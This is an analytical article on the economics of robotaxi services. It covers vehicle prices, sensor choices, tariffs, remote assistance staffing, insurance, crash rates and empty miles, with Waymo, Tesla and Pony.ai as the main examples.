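- Cost per paid mile: $0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.411) = about $1.61

The cheaper car saves 25 cents per mile driven, or about 42 cents per paid mile. That comes to about $1.80 on a 4.25-mile ride.

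| Price of the car | Cost per mile driven | Cost per paid mile | Car's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1.70 | $2.89 | 59% |
| $100,000 | $1.20 | $2.04 | 42% |
| $50,000 | $0.95 | $1.61 | 26% |
| $25,000 | $0.83 | $1.40 | 15% |
| Free | $0.70 | $1.19 | 0% |

Every $10,000 off the price saves the same amount, about 8.5 cents per paid mile. But each halving removes fewer dollars than the last. Going from $200,000 to $100,000 saves 85 cents per paid mile, and going from $50,000 to $25,000 saves only 21. Even a free car would cost $1.19 per paid mile, because somebody still has to insure it, charge it and clean it, and because it drives 41% of its miles empty. (A cheaper car should also be slightly cheaper to insure, which the table ignores.)

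Waymo therefore has much more to gain from replacing its Jaguars than Baidu has from making the RT6 even cheaper. Once a car costs around $30,000, an operator would do better to look for savings in staff, insurance and miles driven without passengers.

### The dispute over cameras

Tesla stopped fitting radar in 2021 and has never used lidar in its production cars. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, the company reasons that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so a car with enough cameras and computing power should be able to do the same. A February 2026 statement quoted by Finviz similarly holds that the cameras already collect enough information and the unsolved part is interpreting it. Musk also claims that turning off radar made Teslas safer. One argument for this is that a car with several kinds of sensor needs a way to choose which to rely on when they give conflicting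 readings.

Waymo's own problems partly support this. The cars that drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 had lidar, radar and cameras, and presumably detected the cones or barriers well enough. Their software seems to have misinterpreted the sensor data, a problem that a fifth lidar would not have fixed.

In the talk that Electrek describes, Dolgov agreed with Tesla that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching a human driver or building a driver-assistance product. He objected to relying on cameras alone in cars that must be far safer than people. He estimates that each step in reliability, from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A camera-only system may improve quickly at first and then stall below the level that a driverless service needs. He showed an example from a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera detected almost nothing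 but lidar detected a pedestrian beside the road.

Dolgov also argues that a driverless car needs backup sensors anyway, so it may as well have ones that fail in different conditions. *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving* quotes this point from the same talk. On an unlit street, two cameras can both fail to detect a child, but a camera and a lidar probably won't both fail.

These examples show that cameras sometimes miss things, but not how often that causes a crash. Waymo also found that visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with any of them removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But visibility is not the same as safety, and a system designed around three types of sensor may suffer more from lacking one than a system designed for cameras alone would. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo,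 which has a long head start in meeting them.

Tesla and Waymo also disagree about what kind of driving experience matters. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) explains that Tesla trains its software on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", because certain problems only appear when no human is there to handle them. If so, experience should be measured in miles driven without a human supervisor.

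Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in early August 2026 to one million by early September and more than 3.3 million in October. By mid-November, Tesla was running all eight of its driverless markets around the clock. Electrek had dismissed the service in early August as basically a demonstration, but Tesla has since driven too much for that description to fit. Waymo had still driven about 90 times as far, passing 300 million autonomous miles by the end of October, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

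The safety evidence is much stronger for Waymo than for Tesla. Waymo (2026) reports that over 270 million miles, its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians, and 86% fewer with cyclists, than human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own, but the sample is large. Electrek estimates that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a monitor in the front seat. That figure comes mostly from early, supervised driving, and it depends on which human crashes are counted. In January, Tesla's fleet had about one crash per 55,000 miles, while American drivers have about one per 200,000 miles, or one per 500,000 counting only police-reported crashes.

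Tesla hasn't yet driven enough unsupervised miles to show how its safety compares with that of human drivers. Human drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes in 3.3 million miles, and far fewer serious injuries, so a good or bad record over that distance could easily be luck. Musk told investors that the need to avoid injuries limits how fast the service can expand, and that robotaxi mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, according to a transcript on AllMind. If that growth continues, Tesla will probably have a useful sample within months.

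Electrek puts Tesla's cost advantage at about $20,000 a car. In the base case, that saves $5,000 a year, which is 10 cents per mile driven, 17 cents per paid mile or 72 cents per ride. This is a useful saving, but other expenses could easily cancel it. At the wage of $1.39 a mile used earlier for a human driver, keeping a supervisor aboard for 7% of miles would be enough. At one crash per 55,000 miles, a base-case car would have about 0.9 crashes a year, so an average cost of $5,500 per crash in repairs, claims and lost rides would also use up the $5,000.

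Sensors also explain little of the gap between Morgan Stanley's cost estimates of 81 cents a mile for Tesla and $1.43 for Waymo. Tesla's cheaper sensors account for about 10 cents of the 62-cent difference. If Tesla turns out to be much cheaper, the main reason will probably be that it builds its own cars in large numbers in the United States.

### How long the car lasts

The base case spreads the price of the car over five years, or 250,000 miles. The cost per paid mile would rise from $2.04 to $2.51 if the car lasted only three years, and fall to $1.84 if it lasted seven. Durability can therefore matter as much as price. A $50,000 car that lasts three years costs $1.85 per paid mile, almost the same as a $100,000 car that lasts seven.

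But heavy use may wear the car out sooner. If a $100,000 car lasts 250,000 miles, its depreciation is 40 cents a mile whether it covers that distance in three years or seven. A busier schedule then lowers only the per-mile cost of interest, parking and insurance.

The driving system can also become outdated before the car wears out. Waymo has used the Jaguar as its main robotaxi since 2020, and the sixth-generation kit already has sharper cameras and a lower price. Dolgov warns against rejecting lidar because of today's prices, which he says will soon be out of date. That is a good argument for lidar, but it also means that an operator who buys thousands of cars now may compete in three years with one who paid much less.

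Ordinary car owners recover part of the purchase price when they sell. If the base-case operator could sell each car for $20,000 after five years, the cost per paid mile would fall by about 12 cents. A used robotaxi is unlikely to sell for that much. longform.social argues that nobody wants an old Jaguar with a worn battery and sensors the buyer can't use, and reports that Waymo's used batteries will store electricity for power grids in California and Texas. Selling the battery for $5,000 would cut the cost by about 3 cents per paid mile.

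Tesla can sell a retired Model Y to someone who wants to drive it, but a retired Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its value depends on the software still working and on regulators still allowing it to drive.

### Tariffs and design rules

Based on Carscoops' figures, Waymo pays about twice as much in tariffs on each Ojai van as it does for the sensors and computer. Over five years, the $48,450 duty adds 24 cents per mile driven and 41 cents per paid mile. Halving the base-case car's price would save almost exactly the same amount. Duty on the roughly 2,600 vans that arrived in 2026 would have totaled about $126 million. AutoTechInsight also gives a lower rate of 102.5%, which would reduce the duty by $9,500 per van.

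A federal rule due to take effect in 2027 bars Chinese and Russian technology for connecting cars to networks and assisting drivers. The Ojai avoids the ban because Zeekr ships the vans without such technology and Waymo installs its own in Arizona. The Connected Vehicle Security Act, introduced by Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, could still block the Ojai by banning imports of Chinese-linked vehicles. FutureSearch estimates a 33% chance of some federal action restricting Ojai imports before July 2027, up from 15% in May.

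Waymo's alternative is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia. The order is for 50,000 cars over several years. Shipments are due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, and FutureSearch expects the first paid ride around May 2027. A ban would probably hurt Waymo more by delaying it than by raising the price of its cars. An Ojai costs about $86,000 before Waymo adds anything to it, so the Ioniq 5 would be more expensive only if Hyundai charged more than that for the bare car.

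Cars without steering wheels face a regulatory obstacle because many federal safety standards were written with a human driver in mind. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet these standards. A company whose design doesn't comply can ask for an exemption, but federal law limits exemptions to 2,500 cars a year per manufacturer. Tesla certified the Cybercab as compliant, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an audit of that claim on 3 September 2026, the day the car began carrying passengers in Austin.

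If the audit goes against Tesla, the company may have to redesign the car or accept the cap and lose most of the savings from mass production. Suppose Tesla recovers $500 million in design and factory costs over five years. That adds $800 to each car at 125,000 cars a year, but $40,000 at 2,500 a year, which is twice what leaving out the lidar saves. Congress seems unlikely to change the rules soon, so the Ojai's removable steering wheel looks like a sensible precaution. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on self-driving cars, has not advanced since a House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February, and FutureSearch gives it or a similar bill a 2% chance of becoming law before January 2027.

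## Which running costs remain without a driver?

The base case would cost $1.19 per paid mile even if the car were free, with 85 cents going to running costs and 34 cents to insurance and parking. Every car needs electricity, tyres and insurance, whoever drives it. But an Uber driver also wipes down the seats, plugs the car in, returns forgotten phones and lifts suitcases without separate pay. A robotaxi operator has to pay somebody for each of these jobs, though it hopes to pay less for insurance because its cars crash less often.

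### Depot and roadside work

Most of this work happens in depots. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they support their driverless vehicles. His office published the replies as one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). In its letter, Waymo lists mechanics, electricians who look after the chargers, security guards, facilities managers and "service specialists" who get the cars ready for passengers. It creates many of these jobs through partner companies. Pony.ai relies on partners even more when it operates abroad, where local firms manage and maintain the whole fleet, according to 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026).

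Cleaning is probably the most expensive depot job. The Zurich researchers assumed one $15 clean for every 40 rides, or about one every two days for the base-case car. At 19 rides a day, that car may well need a quick clean every day, which would cost 79 cents a ride, or 19 cents per paid mile.

The operator still has to pay for electricity and for someone to plug in the car. If the car uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 8 cents for every mile driven, including miles without a passenger. A depot worker who costs $25 an hour and spends six minutes a day plugging in and unplugging the car adds 3 cents per paid mile. Handling lost property adds another cent or two per paid mile if riders leave something behind on one ride in 200 and each item takes half an hour to find, store and return.

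Prices for roadside help are easier to find, because gig workers post their job offers online. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes an offer on the delivery app DoorDash to close the door of a Waymo in Atlanta after a rider left it open. The offer paid $6.25 for accepting the job and $5 for finishing it. In Los Angeles, drivers on the towing app Honk reported getting up to $24 for closing a door and up to $80 for a tow.

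Waymo called doors left open "not too common". If this happens on one ride in 500, a $24 fee to have the door shut averages about 5 cents a ride. The delay can cost more than the fee, because the car can't leave until somebody shuts the door, and gig workers have spent up to an hour looking for the car. The base-case car would normally complete almost one ride in that time. A powered door would avoid both the fee and the delay.

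An empty car also has nobody to protect it from vandalism. Demonstrators in Los Angeles burned at least six Waymos in June 2025. Replacing six of the company's Jaguars at $150,000 to $200,000 each would cost about $1 million, or roughly $350 for every car in a fleet of 3,000.

### How remote assistance works

When it is unclear how a Waymo should proceed, the car sends a question to a pool of remote assistants. Whoever is free answers and returns to the pool, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice. The question may be as simple as whether the seats are clean, or it may be a request for a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anybody replies.

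Waymo's assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. An entirely US-based senior team deals with crashes, police officers and tow trucks. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that a separate rider support team contacts passengers when the car detects that a trip has gone wrong.

Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training. Remote driving can avoid an $80 tow and a long wait, but the assistant has to steer over a mobile connection, where a delay of a third of a second can be dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 0.15 seconds from its American centres and 0.25 seconds from the Philippines. Delay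 matters much less when assistants give advice that the car checks before following.

### Cars per assistant

The cost of remote assistance depends mainly on how many cars each assistant can cover. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet included cars in depots, so each assistant covered fewer than 43 cars on the road.

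Tesla's assistants typically work 7.5 hours a shift and at most five days in a row. If Waymo's staff worked five such shifts a week, the company would need about 310 people to keep 70 on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

Remote assistants' pay is harder to estimate. TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, advertised for assistants in 2026 without listing a salary. The examples below assume that an assistant costs $35 an hour in the United States and $10 in the Philippines, including benefits, equipment and supervision. Waymo splits its assistants about evenly between the two countries, so the average is $22.50.

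> assistance cost per paid mile = (hourly cost × 24) ÷ (cars per assistant × paid miles per car per day)

| Cars per assistant on duty | Cost per paid mile in the base case |
|---|---|
| 3 | $2.23 |
| 10 | $0.67 |
| 43 | $0.16 |
| 100 | $0.07 |

If each remote assistant covered three cars, the assistants would cost more than the drivers they replace. A driver's time cost $1.76 per paid mile in the earlier five-mile example. Chinese regulators long required roughly this ratio but have since loosened it, according to Human Progress. Chinese wages are lower, but even at $6 an hour, staffing at that ratio would have cost about 60 cents per paid mile, so a rule change can matter as much to a Chinese operator as a cheaper car.

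Raising the number of cars per assistant from 43 to 100 would save 9 cents per paid mile, and any further increase could save at most another 7. Waymo's actual cost is probably already nearer 11 cents than 16, because its cars drive more than the base-case car. Its 3,000 cars drive four million miles a week, or about 69,000 miles a year each.

### What one stop costs

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step in, but California makes operators report stops. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment and Pilot* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as when a car has stopped and can't proceed without outside help. Operators include stops of 30 seconds or more in their fleet totals and describe each stop of two minutes or more.

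Hubbard's third-quarter count for Waymo was 161,824 stops, about 4 per 100 rides. If the count follows the state's 30-second threshold, it leaves out most of the quick questions. It may also include stops the car would have resolved on its own, since Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, although rides fell by 3% and empty driving increased. Remote help therefore seems to grow with miles driven, whether or not anybody is in the car. Waymo told Markey in February that requests for help per mile were falling and that it expected this to continue. The flat rate is mild evidence against that, but Waymo returned to freeways during the third quarter, so the two quarters involved different driving.

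The rate was 9.3 stops per 1,000 paid miles, or one every 107 miles. The cost per paid mile is the hours the assistant spends on one stop, multiplied by the assistant's hourly cost and divided by 107.

| Assistant's time per stop | Philippines, $10 an hour | United States, $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 5 minutes | 0.8 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 15 minutes | 2.3 cents | 8.2 cents |

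Waymo's reference to "seconds" suggests that the top row is the closest match for an ordinary stop. Some stops take far longer. Several Zoox cars got stuck at a police scene in Las Vegas and took about 10 minutes to free, even with remote help, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026).

If each stop takes a minute to handle, the stops cost at most about half a cent per paid mile, while the whole team costs 11 to 16 cents. Waymo's cars drove about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty, and at California's rate that distance involves fewer than two stops. Assistants presumably spend the rest of the hour answering shorter questions, dealing with crashes and waiting. Better software will therefore save little until the operator can safely put fewer people on duty.

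### Staffing for the worst hour

The number of people an operator needs depends on its busiest hour. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm this and wait for the answer. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., however, requests began to arrive faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars sat at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

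Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Ordinary traffic caused some of them. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Even at $80 a tow, those retrievals would have cost only about $5,000. Emergency crews moved two of the cars, so part of the cost fell on the public.

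Philip Koopman, a driverless safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's robotaxi stalls after the San Francisco power outage an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such failures (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

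Doubling the assistants on duty all year would cost the base-case car another 16 cents per paid mile every day, though the extra staff would be needed on only a few evenings. Training depot workers to help in an emergency would be cheaper. Waymo has responded mainly by changing its software. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send assistants fewer questions, and it gets an alert when questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. This should help in the next blackout. An earthquake or a mobile network failure would raise different questions, which Waymo will also have to predict.

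### Adding up the support bill

The base case allows 50 cents for running costs per mile driven, or 85 cents per paid mile. The table shows one way to divide this allowance. The entry for tyres and repairs assumes 10 cents per mile driven.

| Item | Assumption | Cents per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.4 kWh a mile at 20 cents | 14 |
| Tyres and repairs | 10 cents per mile driven | 17 |
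| Cleaning | $15 once a day | 19 |
| Plugging in | 6 minutes a day at $25 an hour | 3 |
| Lost property | One ride in 200, half an hour each | 1 |
| Calls from riders | One ride in 40, 5 minutes each | 1 |
| Open doors | One ride in 500, $24 each | 1 |
| Remote assistance | One assistant per 43 cars | 16 |
| Total | | 72 |

The remaining 13 cents has to cover mobile data, card fees, depot managers and anything that goes wrong. A human driver also pays for electricity and tyres, so the new expense is the 41 cents in the last six rows before the total. Cleaning and remote assistance make up 35 cents of that. If one clean every 40 rides is enough, the new expense falls to 31 cents.

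### How insurers price a robotaxi

Insurers start with the claims they expect a car to cause in a year and add a margin:

> premium = claims per year × average claim + margin for rare large losses and the insurer's own costs

American cars have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to research that Waymo cites. That rate counts a crash once for each vehicle involved. Counting each crash only once gives 1.9, close to the one per 500,000 miles mentioned earlier. At the 3.3 rate, a car with a human driver that covers 50,000 miles a year would have 0.165 crashes a year, or about one every six years. If the average claim is $30,000, expected claims are about $5,000 a year. A $3,000 margin brings the premium to $8,000, leaving $2,000 of the base case's $10,000 for parking.

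The best evidence that robotaxis can get cheaper insurance comes from China. When Pony.ai renewed the insurance on its newest cars in 2026, the premium per car fell by 19%, according to the company's third-quarter filing. The premium is now about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

A lower premium is more convincing than a company's own safety claims because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. It isn't proof, though, since an insurer might accept a thin margin to win a growing customer, and Pony.ai doesn't give the premium in money or describe what the policy covers. At 40% of $8,000, the base-case operator would pay $3,200 a year and save $4,800, or 16 cents per paid mile. Most of that saving was already there in 2025, and the latest drop accounts for less than 3 cents of it.

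### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counted its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it used police records and mileage data from the same areas, limited to ordinary passenger vehicles and to roads other than freeways. It then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Finally, it raised the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash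 type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison that covered 56.7 million miles.

Even without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates vary by city. Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five metropolitan areas, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. An operator should therefore save most on insurance in cities where human drivers have the most injury crashes per mile.

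The comparison has two main weaknesses as a basis for pricing insurance. It uses all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, when an insurer would want to know about taxi and Uber drivers, for whom Waymo says no public data exist. The driving conditions are also mild. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stick to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

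The worst crashes are still too rare to measure well. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three events, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the true number were several times higher, the cars would still be much safer than human drivers. But these crashes produce the most expensive claims, and insurers have little data to estimate them.

Minor damage also costs money. Hubbard reports 201 collisions involving Waymo's cars in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second despite 18% more driving. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters. California counts any contact, however slight, and in the national data 41% of Waymo's crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. At the third-quarter rate, a base-case car would have about 0.3 collisions a year. If each cost $5,000 in repairs and lost rides,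 they would add 5 cents per paid mile.

Crash reports don't show who has to pay, so earlier research used insurance claims, which are closer to what an insurer pays for. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers, including drivers of the newest cars. Their 2024 study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The injury figure is based on only two claims, when about 26 were expected. These early results are consistent with the larger crash comparison available now.

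Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, in which the driver behind is usually at fault. If most of those drivers were human, Waymo's share of the claims would be smaller than its share of the crashes.

If an insurer accepts the 82% reduction and applies it to all claims, expected claims on the base-case car fall from $5,000 to $900. With the same $3,000 margin, the premium is $3,900, which saves 14 cents per paid mile. That premium is 49% of the human driver's, close to Pony.ai's figure in 2025. But the insurer may want a bigger margin for a technology with a short record. If it doubles the margin to $6,000, the saving falls to 4 cents per paid mile.

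### One operator and one set of software

A bigger margin is reasonable. After a crash involving an Uber, the driver, the driver's insurer and the platform's insurer may all share the cost. A robotaxi operator usually owns or manages the car, maintains it and runs the software, so an injured person has one obvious, wealthy company to sue. The operator is also responsible for its remote staff. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

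Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so a fault in one car is probably in all of them, and a regulator has reason to stop the whole fleet. When a human taxi driver misjudges a junction, the firm's other drivers are no more likely to do the same.

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, CBT News recounts. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. Cruise recalled all 950 cars in its fleet because they had the same fault.

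By the time California suspended its permits three weeks later, Cruise was also in trouble because state officials said it had not told them about the dragging. Federal and state penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise also settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million.

A $10 million crash settlement would be disastrous for a small fleet. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so a settlement of that size works out at about $2 a mile, nearly as much as the full cost of a paid mile in the base case. Spread over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would come to less than 4 cents a mile. Large operators can therefore absorb the cost of severe crashes much more easily, which gives them another advantage over newcomers.

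The settlement and penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The crash was one reason for that decision, but General Motors also cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. By then, Cruise had lost more than a year of commercial service. At base-case prices, 950 parked cars cost about $91,000 a day in fixed costs alone. An ordinary liability policy pays the injured person but doesn't cover the cost of an idle fleet or restore a regulator's trust.

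Waymo has brought in Allianz Partners to work on insurance, claims and safety research in Europe before it opens in London and Munich. A partner like this can spread the cost of a severe injury, but Waymo would still bear most of the loss if a regulator stopped its cars.

### Does cheaper insurance pay for the support staff?

In the base case, insurance at Pony.ai's ratio saves 16 cents per paid mile, which is almost exactly the cost of one assistant for every 43 cars but does not cover the cleaning as well. Even free insurance would save only 27 cents per paid mile, while the work the driver used to do costs 31 to 41 cents.

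The saving on driver pay easily covers the gap. At $1.76 per paid mile, it is more than four times the higher estimate of the support bill. The base case's $2.04 already includes support work and full-price insurance, so Pony.ai's insurance discount would lower an operator's cost to about $1.88. If the insurer doubled its margin instead, as in the Waymo example, the cost would fall only to about $2.00.

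## How much of its driving earns money?

The base-case car drives 50,000 miles a year but has a passenger for only about 29,450 of them. Fares from those miles have to cover the cost of the empty miles and the hours when the car is parked. Better dispatching can cut only some of this waste, because people want far more rides at 6 p.m. than at 3 a.m.

### Sizing a fleet for the evening rush

Imagine a town where people request 1,900 rides a day and each car can complete two an hour, including the drive to the pickup.

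| Time of day | Requests per hour | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight–6 a.m. | 20 | 10 |
| 6–10 a.m. | 100 | 50 |
| 10 a.m.–4 p.m. | 60 | 30 |
| 4–5 p.m. | 150 | 75 |
| 5–7 p.m. | 200 | 100 |
| 7–8 p.m. | 150 | 75 |
| 8 p.m.–midnight | 80 | 40 |

An operator needs 100 cars to serve everybody, and 90 of them will be idle at 3 a.m. At base-case prices, each car has fixed costs of $96 a day, and a 4.25-mile ride adds $3.61 in running costs. The last column below shows the cost of adding 25 cars divided by the number of extra rides they make possible.

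| Fleet | Rides per day | Rides per car | Average cost per ride | Cost of each extra ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 1,600 | 32 | $6.60 | — |
| 75 cars | 1,800 | 24 | $7.60 | $15.59 |
| 100 cars | 1,900 | 19 | $8.65 | $27.58 |

The last 25 cars in a fleet of 100 are useful for only two hours a day, so each ride they add costs $27.58, more than the average Uber fare of $24.62. At a flat fare of $15, the operator would make about $13,300 a day with 75 cars and $12,100 with 100. With 75 cars, however, a quarter of the people who want a ride between 5 and 7 p.m. can't get one, and some of them may stop opening the app at other times. The bigger fleet would pay off if its reliability attracted about 110 more rides a day outside the rush, and charging more at busy times would also help.

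Waymo seems to turn away few riders. It fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The 75-car fleet in the example serves almost the same share. But the 4.5% of requests that Waymo didn't fulfill probably understates unmet demand, because someone who sees a long wait may close the app without requesting a ride.

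### Empty miles in California

Operators in California have to tell the state how far their cars drive while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup and with a rider aboard. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of their 33.3 million miles, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier.

The second-quarter figures below come from Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, and the third-quarter figures come from Hubbard. The third-quarter split between waiting and pickup miles is an estimate based on Hubbard's finding that miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%.

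| Waymo in California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles with a rider | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Miles to pickups | 4.2 million | About 4.9 million |
| Miles with no ride assigned | 7.4 million | About 11.1 million |
| Empty miles per ride | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Waymo's cars drove about 5.2 million more miles than in the previous quarter, but had a rider for only 0.8 million of them.

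If the car still drives 50,000 miles a year, the higher empty share raises the base-case cost from $2.04 to $2.30 per paid mile, because each additional empty mile replaces a paid one. If the car kept all its paid miles and drove about 6,500 extra empty ones, the cost would rise only to $2.15, because the extra miles use electricity and tyres but don't require another car. Empty driving is therefore most expensive when it results from a shortage of riders.

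Hubbard offers three possible explanations. Waymo may have added cars faster than riders. Its rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, while the fleet kept growing. Waymo may also have sent cars into new areas before opening service there, since the state approved a much larger service area in mid-August. Or the cars may have been badly distributed while Waymo gradually returned to freeways after a pause.

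A surplus of cars seems the most likely main cause, because most of the extra empty miles had no ride assigned. But preparing for new areas would also add miles with no ride assigned. Rides recovered to 357,000 a week in September, so any summer surplus may already have shrunk. The fourth-quarter figures may not settle the question, because California barred Waymo from freeways again in November.

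The public data don't include the number of cars or the reason for each empty mile, and the state redacts the breakdown of rides by neighbourhood. The data also can't show how much parked cars cost. An operator can lower its share of empty miles by leaving every car where the last rider got out, but the next rider may wait longer.

### Do human drivers do any better?

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025, and found that about 46% were driven without a passenger. For comparison, it cites a 2019 estimate by Henao and colleagues that Uber and Lyft drivers have no passenger for more than 40% of their miles.

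Waymo was therefore close to the human figure in the second quarter of 2026 and probably worse in the third. The comparison is rough because the human estimate is seven years old and gives only a lower limit. Still, robotaxis have not brought the large improvement some people expected. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026) that industry insiders had promised very low levels of empty driving.

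An equal share of empty miles also costs Waymo more than it costs Uber, whose drivers buy their own electricity or petrol.

### How many rides does each car give?

Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's figures of roughly 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car per day, close to the 19 in the base case.

The average number of rides per car probably varies widely between cities. California's cars each gave at most about 24 rides a day in September, based on the fleet sizes in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Subtracting the state's 357,000 weekly rides from the total of 500,000 leaves 143,000 for the roughly 1,900 cars elsewhere, or about 11 a day each.

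That lower figure is uncertain because the fleet and ride counts come from different months, and "more than 500,000" could mean well above 500,000. At 550,000 rides a week, cars outside California would average about 15 a day. The gap still matters because a base-case car with 41.1% of its miles empty costs $1.79 per paid mile at 24 rides a day and $2.90 at 11.

Even a busy robotaxi spends most of the day without a passenger. If traffic averages 15 miles an hour, 24 rides of 4.25 miles take 6.8 hours, about a third of a 20-hour working day. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars waited about 18 minutes between rides at the end of 2025, down from an average of 28.6 minutes since the service began.

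El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the whole fleet's driving at about 50 million miles a quarter. That is about 50,000 miles a year for each of 4,000 cars, the same as the base case. The true average is probably higher, since Waymo had fewer cars for much of the year.

Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To keep 20,000 cars as busy as today's fleet, it would need about 2.5 million rides a week, five times as many as now.

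### Getting more rides from the same cars

A larger fleet should shorten the drive to each pickup, because a free car is more likely to be nearby. If free cars are spread randomly, the average straight-line distance in miles is:

> distance to the nearest free car = 0.5 ÷ √(free cars per square mile)

Herger's figures imply about 3.6 Waymo cars per square mile in the San Francisco area. If a quarter of them are available, the nearest is about half a mile away on average. Quadrupling the fleet in the same area would halve that distance, but this would save only about 13 cents in running costs per ride. Riders would probably care more about the shorter wait.

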